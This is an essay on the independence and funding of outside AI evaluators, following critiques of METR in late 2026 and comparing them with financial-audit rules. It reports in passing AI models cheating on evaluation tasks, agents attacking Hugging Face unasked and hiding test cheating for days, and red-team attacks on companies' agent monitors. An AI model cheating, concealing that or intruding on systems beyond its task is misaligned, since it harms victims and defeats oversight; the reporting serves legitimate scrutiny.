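# Defending the independence of AI evaluators when their funding is attacked

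## What AI evaluators do and why answering critics is a dilemma

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety practices. A model is the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous tendencies, such as deception. Some also check whether a company's safeguards work as the company says they do. The field is young, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work in it full time, at specialised nonprofits and at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

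One of the nonprofits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. In the last months of 2026, critics attacked METR over its funding and personal ties, and METR had to decide whether to answer them. That decision is difficult, partly because of how evaluators get their access and money.

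### From access to publication

Anyone can test a publicly available model. Of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese models. METR worked with the developer on the other twelve, because developers can provide things the public cannot get, such as unreleased models, versions without safety guardrails, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and internal documents. Few evaluators receive much of this. Brundage and colleagues found that most can only send the model questions and read its replies. They seldom have more than a few weeks for the work, and often have only days.

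METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state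 of the art and would not fully automate AI research.

Readers cannot repeat this work themselves. The time horizon depends on what the evaluator counts as cheating, and the final conclusion rests partly on information that only the evaluator saw. Much of what an evaluation gives the public is therefore the evaluator's judgement, so it matters a great deal whether anything has biased that judgement.

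Evaluators can also face limits on what they publish. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before it appeared. METR said that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change any conclusions or soften any passages as a result of the review. But it also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

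Evaluators also review companies' own safety reports. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version. An evaluator who has read the full text can tell outsiders whether the redacted passages matter.

The same problem arises with the evaluator's own reports. Redaction here mainly means a company's removal of confidential material from an evaluator's report before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how much control this can give companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four. This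 time the companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Some evaluators are embedded, meaning their staff work inside the company with access close to that of employees. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and later a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which an outsider sending questions to a public model could not have looked for. But this access also gives the evaluator more of the company's secrets to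 keep. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which METR applies to its relationships with companies and its funding as well as to what it learns about models.

### Access as a favour

No general rule obliges AI companies to give evaluators access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers take part voluntarily and keep most of the leverage, under private contracts that are negotiated one at a time and rarely visible to the public or regulators. The paper argues for more outside examination, and several of its authors work for evaluators, three of them for METR, so they have an interest in the matter. But the industry's own account is much the same. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as something its firms carry out "where appropriate".

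The main exception is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to undergo independent outside evaluation, at least where they can find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

Companies that give evaluators access voluntarily can also stop providing it, sometimes perhaps for mundane reasons. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, recalled how hard it had been to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems and both organisations kept changing their points of contact. METR's public list has no evaluations between March 2023, when it reported on GPT-4 and Claude, and August 2024.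 METR may still have had access during that period without publishing, but nothing in the arrangements of those years guaranteed it.

The possibility of losing access can influence an evaluator even if no company threatens to withdraw it. METR has been frank about this. In its four-company exercise, it let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributed the exercise's design and some smaller judgement calls to its need for strong working relationships with the companies, but stood by its conclusions. The admission is credible because an organisation has little reason to invent one, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much the influence mattered.

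### Who pays

Examinations of this kind are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited one, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and that one relying mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's word costs $1 million or more, though they stress how uncertain these figures are. A funder is whoever pays for an evaluator's work, directly or through an intermediary, and each kind of funder has its own drawback.

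The simplest arrangement is for the company being evaluated to pay, as companies do for financial audits. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract then has a reason to please the client. The standard warning is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Even an evaluator that takes nothing from a company has a reason to please it, because it needs the company to grant access for future evaluations.

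Philanthropists pay for much of the current evaluation work. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. Donations let an evaluator avoid depending on clients for money, but it then depends on the continued support of donors, who may be few. Epoch AI's *Funders*, the donor list of a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, shows more than $34 million from a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, between April 2025 and October 2026. Losing a donor of that size would be a serious problem for the recipient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a field that needs to grow.

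Governments can pay outside evaluators or do the testing themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It also supports METR, which has a small contract with the European AI Office. Brundage and colleagues see expertise as the problem with relying on governments, since most struggle to match private salaries, keep specialists and move as fast as the companies. The example of the UK institute suggests that a determined government can partly overcome these problems.

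Insurers that must pay for harm from AI have a reason to fund evaluators, because they want an accurate estimate of the risk, whether or not the estimate is favorable to the developer. But some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, so they have no reason to pay anyone to measure it. Businesses that buy AI services could also help fund evaluators, but they would mostly want to know about the products they are buying, and much of what worries METR concerns models that developers run internally.

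A last possibility, proposed in Tech Policy Press, is for the leading AI companies to pay jointly into an assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members. Evaluators would then depend on the industry as a whole instead of a single client, which is better only if somebody outside the industry decides who gets the money. Brundage and colleagues looked at most of these options and did not recommend one, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives to payment by the client perform.

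### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Every funder has drawbacks, so a critic can find fault with any evaluator's funding. The implications of that criticism depend on which of two questions is in dispute. One is whether outsiders should examine AI companies, and with what powers. The other is whether a particular evaluator is independent enough to deserve trust.

The answers can differ, as they did after Enron. Hardly anyone defended Arthur Andersen's independence, but American legislators still required large companies to be audited. In the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, they raised the standard of independence and set up a public board to inspect auditors' work. Conversely, someone could think METR scrupulously honest and, without contradiction, oppose any law that forced companies to let it in.

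The two questions are related, because a law that requires outside evaluation achieves little if no suitable evaluator exists, and in a field of a few hundred people, doubt about one organisation affects a noticeable share of the available evaluators. But a finding against one evaluator is a reason to look for another, or to change the rules evaluators work under. Concluding that companies should evaluate themselves requires further argument.

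### The dilemma

Suppose that legislators are debating whether AI companies must admit evaluators, and a critic writes that the best-known evaluator cannot be impartial because of who its donors are. The evaluator can let this pass or reply. The case for thinking that it loses either way runs as follows:

1. If the evaluator leaves the charge unanswered, trust in the evaluator falls.
2. If it answers, it spreads the charge to people who had not heard it and keeps attention on itself.
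3. Attention to the evaluator crowds out the question of outside checks.
4. So both courses are costly.

Staying silent hurts the evaluator. If the second and third premises hold, answering also hurts the wider debate, because it shifts the argument from whether anyone should check AI companies to who pays this evaluator. The dilemma shows only that both courses do harm, not which does more harm or whether the charge is true. If the donors really have bent the evaluator's judgement, it should lose trust, and an evaluator could easily use the dilemma as a respectable excuse for avoiding a fair question.

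Each of the three premises is an empirical claim that could be false. An evaluator might stay silent and keep people's trust if few of the people who matter ever hear the charge, or if those who hear it give it little weight. An answer might reach only readers who already know the accusation, and it might settle the matter for them. And the two questions may not compete for a fixed amount of public attention, because a quarrel over one evaluator's donors could bring in people who had never wondered whether anyone examines AI companies.

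## The dispute over METR from September to December 2026

METR faced this choice in September 2026, after the head of a company it evaluates publicly recommended METR. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow improvements in their models' capabilities, because AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to attack it. METR had investigated the incident over the summer.

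Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was for every leading AI company to host an ongoing team of embedded evaluators. They would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei mentioned METR in a parenthesis as an example of a suitable evaluator, and compared the arrangement to bank regulators sometimes placing supervisors among a bank's staff. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and the third was for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

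The other two steps depend on the first, since an agreed limit does little if nobody can check that companies follow it. The parenthesis therefore linked METR to a plan for slowing the whole industry. People who opposed the plan now had a reason to attack METR, as did people who wanted outside checks but distrusted any checker Anthropic would pick for itself.

### A week of attacks

Kevin Bass (2026) attacked METR in a long post on X on 14 September. He wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the dominant funder of the organisations around METR. He argued that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail too, so METR could not harm Anthropic without endangering its own funding. He added that the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which backs journalism about AI, and said this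 meant one network was selling both the problem and the solution. He called for a congressional investigation.

Bass also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which his own argument does not support. He describes a METR donor that grows richer when Anthropic does, and METR takes no money from Anthropic. Such a donor could still create a conflict of interest, but the word "payroll" made the charge easier to deny.

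The New York Post published its own attack on 15 September. The next day SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a more detailed one, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). It began with personal ties. METR had disclosed in a report that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

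Gyges then turned to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges valued in the millions of dollars. The essay also linked METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI safety. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Coefficient once funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges wrote that METR has mostly cut that tie, but that it recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admitted to having no proof.

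The remaining objections would apply to METR even if its finances raised no concerns. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff will know this while they are working there.

Gyges still wanted oversight of AI companies, above all by government, because a company cannot opt out of it. Gyges also wanted METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, and suggested that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Gyges respected METR's candour but called the comparison with bank regulators a malicious lie and said METR was complicit because it had failed to correct it.

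The comparison does make the arrangement look better than it was, because METR had an invitation rather than a bank supervisor's legal authority. But Gyges was less fair to describe Amodei's proposal as a call for self-regulation, because Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other companies. The criticism fits Anthropic's own commitment better, since that was voluntary and Anthropic was choosing its own evaluator.

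Critics used the same opportunity to make different arguments in two articles published on 17 September. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), in Tech Policy Press, asked whether the AI industry should be regulating itself at all. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition while preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to Amodei's power, and that objection would be just as strong if METR had no donors.

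In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Hudson Crozier (2026) accused Anthropic's allies of backing organisations that warn the public about possible harms from AI. This accusation is broader than the one Gyges made. Readers who believe it have less reason to trust the evaluator and less reason to think there are harms to check for.

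The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry", joined in on 21 September. Its paper *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation, and described both groups as partisans posing as neutral experts to become overseers of a technology. As evidence against METR, the paper cited the views of METR's chief executive on immigration and METR's collaboration with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the American government. It also presented compulsory embedding of evaluators as part of the problem.

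Two of the attacks cited RAND, for opposite reasons. Gyges saw its grant as an indirect route for philanthropic money from Anthropic's investors, and wanted the government to take over AI evaluation. The Foundation for Freedom Online saw RAND as an arm of the government, and wanted the government and its allies to have no part in it. METR could not have satisfied both by changing its funders, because replacing its donors with public money would have met part of Gyges's objection but strengthened the Foundation's.

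### Doubts in the White House and the industry

Axios's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported on 18 September that some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Some critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety.

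The White House, however, wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. An official told Curi that the companies understood the government's voluntary framework and could slow down their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about evaluators, because if closeness to an AI company is disqualifying, the company's own staff should be disqualified first. Curi did not attribute both views to the same officials, and someone could hold both by arguing that a compromised evaluator is worse than none because it gives the public false comfort. But that argument depends on the value of METR's work, which a list of its ties is not enough to establish.

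Others proposed different candidates. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and omit measures such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He may be right, though his firm competes for this kind of work. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. They would have plenty of expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but some people thought the plan unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack.

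Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed the companies' disclosures but complained that they depended on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think was enough. Gyges had made a similar point about METR's access, but had also criticised METR.

### How METR and its allies replied

METR's president, Chris Painter, answered the critics in a public thread on 16 September, the day Gyges's essay appeared. Curi also reported two answers from METR in Axios.

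One of METR's answers was that it does not take funding from the leading AI companies. This addresses Bass's remark about the payroll, but not Gyges's financial charges, which were about the free tokens and donors who hold Anthropic stock. Gyges had already accepted that METR refuses cash. In fairness to METR, Curi gave the answer one sentence in a long article, and METR had no control over how much of its case she printed.

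The other answer concerned the Hugging Face investigation, which examined OpenAI's conduct. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The public dates are consistent with this, since METR published its investigation on 26 August and Axios covered the appointment on 9 September. They do not show when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the position, which a suspicious reader would want to know.

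Curi also reported a general defence from AI companies and safety officials, who said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Unlike METR in its two answers, they acknowledged that the ties exist. They presented the ties as a consequence of needing expertise, which may be hard to avoid at the moment because only a few hundred people work full time on evaluation. Gyges would presumably reply that accountants also need expertise and still have to obey rules about whom they may audit.

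The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI, published an open letter on the same day as Curi's article. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and one member of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories argued that all leading AI companies should embed evaluators, and set five conditions for doing it credibly:

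1. Companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.
2. Companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
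3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redaction should be limited in time and serve only to protect such things as security, privacy and trade secrets.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if their findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

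The letter is only loosely a reply to the attacks, and its signatories did not mention METR's critics. They began by welcoming the calls by Amodei, Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft for embedded evaluators, and most of the conditions are demands on the companies. The signatories cited the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms, and wrote that much more work was needed.

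The conditions bear on several of Gyges's complaints, in particular that METR is too small to check Anthropic by itself and that Anthropic could punish it for bad news. They are more lenient than Gyges about money. An evaluator whose donors own shares in an AI company could meet the stated minimum, which covers only ownership, commercial business and payment for results. The donors' shares, like friendships and marriages, would fall under the looser duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. The signatories did not say how strong a conflict has to be before disclosure is no longer enough.

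On 30 September, Chris Painter told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had been observed to do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter described how OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

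METR's funding does not seem to have come up at the hearing, although METR's president testified two weeks after the attacks. In Liu's account, the senators discussed whether developers should pay for the damage their systems do and whether stricter rules would let China take the lead. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads another evaluator, Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Even if no one raised METR's funding, that is weak evidence that the criticism had failed, because the subcommittee may have invited METR's president before the attacks began, and the hearing was about an incident that METR had studied closely.

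METR also kept publishing its ordinary work. The entries on its updates page from late September to early November include a summary of its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Judging by their titles, none of the entries replies to the critics.

### Which evaluators the companies chose

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first partner would be Accenture, a large consulting firm, rather than METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards through Faculty, a specialist AI business. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

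On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, and said that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

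Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic would not be able to silence the six-person METR team because it had no veto over their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can leave an evaluator free to state its conclusions while removing much of the evidence for them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

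The dates make it doubtful that Anthropic added evaluators as a concession to METR's critics, at least in Accenture's case. Anthropic announced that partnership six days after Amodei's essay and three days after the New York Post's attack, and companies seldom settle a programme of that size in less than a week. Amodei had also written "such as METR" from the start, which left room for others. By October, Anthropic had another reason to bring in evaluators, because it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The attacks may have affected how Anthropic presented its choices, but the order of events is not evidence that they did.

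Accenture would also be an odd remedy for the financial objections to METR. It is big enough to answer Gyges's complaint about staff numbers. But it makes its money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when they buy more AI, and it was planning a very large investment alongside the company it would evaluate. On the day of the announcement, the Forum's signatories were asking for evaluators with no other significant commercial business with AI companies. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

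On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four were well chosen but the terms fell short of the pledge. Altman had promised employee-level access, but OpenAI was offering "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed.

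The agreements differ a good deal. Apollo is to place six people in OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. There was only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

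Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it has a more obvious financial tie to OpenAI than METR does, because OpenAI, the company under evaluation, has considered buying it.

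METR therefore kept its place at both companies despite the September attacks. This is little evidence of whether the public trusted METR, since AI companies and the public want different things from an evaluator. A critic could even count the companies' continued confidence against METR.

In late November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and the third concerns embedded evaluators. Legislation could meet Gyges's objection that Anthropic can throw METR out at will if it also limited a company's freedom to replace an evaluator it disliked. It would not by itself change who pays METR.

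### From METR to the whole field

On 28 November, Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) extended the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum and its twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman asked whether the members met the first condition in the Forum's own letter, that evaluators should be meaningfully independent. He mapped the connections between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and evaluators. He found a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. One of his examples was a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

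Bak-Coleman applied a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Under the test, METR's staff imagine publishing the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asked readers to imagine the same structure in another industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would trust such evaluators less, and the example shows why placing a nonprofit between the investor and the evaluator may not reassure anyone. It does not show how much less people should trust the evaluators, or whether the evaluators' findings had been too favorable.

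His argument also has broader implications than those made against METR alone. AI companies already have internal teams that test their products, so the case for bringing in evaluators depends on their being independent of the company. If the whole field lacks that independence, replacing METR with another member of the Forum would not help, and the dispute starts to shift from which evaluator to use to whether outside checks are worth having.

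Bak-Coleman anticipated the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs or changed their minds. He said he was criticising the structure, whatever the individuals had done or intended, and that perceived independence matters as well as actual independence. This criticism is hard for any one evaluator to answer, because METR can change its own donors and rules but not the connections among a dozen organisations. Bak-Coleman did not propose another source of money or say who should examine AI companies in the meantime.

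## What independence means and which ties threaten it

Financial auditing has long made Bak-Coleman's distinction between actual and perceived independence. An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors who cannot check them themselves, and the company pays the auditor, so regulators have had to decide in detail which ties an auditor may have. Their rules do not bind AI evaluators, but they are the most developed of their kind, and Gyges had already cited them against METR.

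### Independence in fact and in appearance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, sets the standard for their auditors in Rule 2-01 of its Regulation S-X. An auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". An auditor who has this capacity still fails the standard if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude otherwise. The international ethics code for accountants has much the same two requirements, which it calls "independence of mind" and "independence in appearance".

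An AI evaluator is independent in fact if its ties do not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would not think they did. Suppose Maya tests a model whose developer employs her husband and pays him partly in shares. She finds that the safeguards fail and reports this as she would for any other company. She is independent in fact, but an outsider who knew about the shares would have good reason to doubt it. Suppose instead that Maya is single, owns no shares and knows nobody at the company, but secretly hopes to work there, so she leaves the most damaging result out of her report. She would appear independent to an outsider who knew all her circumstances but not her thoughts, even though she is not independent in fact.

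Regulators require auditors to appear independent because they cannot observe whether an auditor is biased. This disqualifies some people who would have done honest work. For example, owning a single share in a client disqualifies an auditor, although it would sway hardly anyone. METR could therefore fail a test of this kind without having distorted a finding.

METR also wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots, so it is unfair to accuse it of breaking auditors' rules. But METR now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei has compared that role to a bank supervisor's. It is therefore reasonable to ask how METR would fare under those rules, which were written for people whose word investors rely on.

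### METR's conflict-of-interest policy

METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and to disclosing any that remain in the reports they affect. Its policy includes the thought experiment that Bak-Coleman used against METR: would a reasonable outsider have materially less trust in an assessment after learning of every potential conflict among the staff who worked on it, and how those staff contributed?

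METR's test is close to the SEC's standard, since both depend on what an imaginary outsider who knew all the relevant facts would think. METR's threshold is arguably stricter, because a conflict can make someone trust an assessment materially less even if they still think the evaluator can judge impartially. But the consequences of failing are milder. The SEC will not accept an audit from an auditor who fails its test, whereas METR can publish the assessment with a disclosure. METR's staff also have to guess what an outsider would think, while the accounting firm that Gyges wanted METR to hire would at least be an actual outsider.

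The thought experiment also tests only for conflicts of interest among staff. A donor's shares are not a conflict for the staff working on an assessment, unless one counts the salaries the donor helps to pay. Bak-Coleman applied the test to donors, charities and a whole network of evaluators. His challenge is legitimate, but METR could pass the test as written and still have the problem he describes.

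### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The current version dates from December 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites Charles Foster, a member of METR's policy staff, as one of AEF-1's authors. METR therefore helped write the standard it now reports against. American accountants were in a similar position before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, when their own professional body set auditing standards. The European AI Office's endorsement provides some outside support, but METR also does paid work for that office.

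Most of AEF-1 concerns whether an evaluator could do its work properly. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), it sets conditions of four kinds:

1. **Access.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
2. **Resources.** The evaluator has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
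3. **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator decides what to examine, how to examine it and how to present the results.
4. **Transparency.** The evaluator is open about its methods.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the main clauses on conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 prohibits the company whose system is being evaluated from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist at the end has specific questions based on these clauses, including whether any evaluation staff also work for the company or its direct competitors.

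AEF-1 is much more permissive than the SEC's rules for auditors. It rules out control by the company and handles most other ties through disclosure. The SEC lists many ties that end an auditor's independence even if the auditor discloses them.

### Payment and free tokens

The most obvious tie is payment by the company under evaluation, and METR does not have it. METR refuses company money, which is stricter than the practice in auditing, where the client always pays. The SEC forbids audit fees that depend on the result, and under the international code a firm must normally give up an audit if a publicly listed client provides more than 15 per cent of its fees for five years running. AEF-1 does not rule out ordinary payment either, as long as it does not amount to financial control. If Bass had been right about the payroll, METR would have been paid by a company it evaluates, as auditors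 routinely are.

Free tokens are harder to judge. Tokens are small pieces of text, and AI companies charge customers by the number they use. METR has received free tokens from companies it works with, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator needs to run the model it is testing, and nobody would think better of METR if it paid Anthropic to do so. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, where they save it money. METR does not publish their value, so outsiders cannot check Gyges's estimate or compare the tokens with METR's donations.

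The international ethics code forbids an auditor to accept gifts from a client unless their value is trivial and inconsequential. The tokens that AI companies give METR for testing are more like the records a client must show its auditor than like gifts. Tokens for unrelated research do look like a gift, and METR calls the total "significant". METR discloses that it receives tokens, as its policy would require. Under AEF-1, the tokens would be a problem only if they gave a company financial control over METR, which seems unlikely when several competing companies provide them.

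Adan and colleagues give a different reason to worry about credits from AI companies, which is that the provider can withdraw them. When they classified who controlled the resources in 12 African AI evaluation projects, they therefore counted these credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, while they counted philanthropists' grants as under its control for as long as the grant lasted. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources for running them never had more than partial independence. METR is far richer than most of those projects and could presumably buy tokens if a company stopped giving them away. It could reduce the concern by paying for the tokens it uses in general research and publishing the value of those it still gets free.

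Embedding also gives evaluators smaller benefits. Anthropic has given the six METR staff company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Auditors also work in their clients' offices, and a workspace seems unlikely to sway an evaluator.

### Donors with Anthropic shares

The financial charge that METR has not answered is about what its donors own. Critics describe a path along which the growing value of Anthropic's shares becomes income for METR. It has four links:

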